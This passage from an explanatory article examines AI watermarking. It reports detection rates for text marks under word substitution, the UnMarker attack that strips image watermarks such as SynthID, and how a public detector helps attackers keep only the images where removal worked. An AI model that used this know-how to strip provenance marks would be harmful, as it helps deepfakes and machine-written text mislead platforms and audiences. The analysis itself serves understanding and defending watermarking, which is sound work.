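Its test results support this. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there is less choice of words. Rijo reports in a headline that detection drops to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed.

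Keeping a detector secret doesn't protect a watermark from an editor who can remove it without using the detector, and a patient student could change one word in four. The comparison with the Meta tests is loose because the texts and cut-offs differed, but there too the amount of editing mattered more than whether the editor could check the result with the detector. OpenAI also plans to publish the technology as open source. If it keeps its own key secret, outsiders could study the design and repeat these tests, but they couldn't check for ChatGPT's mark or forge it precisely.

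### Watermarks in images

An evader can alter an image more freely than a text, because small changes to thousands of pixels can be invisible, while even one clumsy word may stand out. UnMarker, an attack that University of Waterloo researchers presented in 2025, exploits this. The attacker doesn't need a detector, and doesn't need to know how the watermark works or even whether the image has one.

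Every such watermark must be invisible and must survive ordinary changes such as cropping and shrinking, and UnMarker relies on both requirements. The Waterloo team argues that only a subtle alteration in how brightness varies across the image can meet both. UnMarker looks for unusual patterns in this variation and disturbs them without visibly changing the picture.

The University of Waterloo's announcement *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that a watermark-removal tool worked more than half the time on different AI models, including with Google's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. It also makes the much stronger claim that the tool can remove any AI image watermark. The title overstates the case, because an attack that works somewhat more than half the time leaves a provider able to recognise a good share of the altered images.

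Still, the result sets a high baseline for blind removal, as paraphrasing does for text. It came before Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026, so public access to the detector can't explain evasion at that level.

A public checker lets an attacker find out which altered images still carry a detectable mark. Suppose a propagandist alters 1,000 images and the attack works on 500 of them. Without access to the detector, he posts all 1,000, and a platform that checks for the mark can label half. With access, he discards the 500 failures and posts only the rest, so the platform catches none of them even though the attack itself has not improved.

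This is harder to measure for removal than for most kinds of evasion. Once the mark is gone, an outsider usually can't show that the image came from Google's model or ever had a mark. Google could count removals if it kept the database of image fingerprints that Gowal and colleagues suggested as a guard against forgery. It could look for images that match a fingerprint but no longer carry the watermark, and compare how common they were before and after October.
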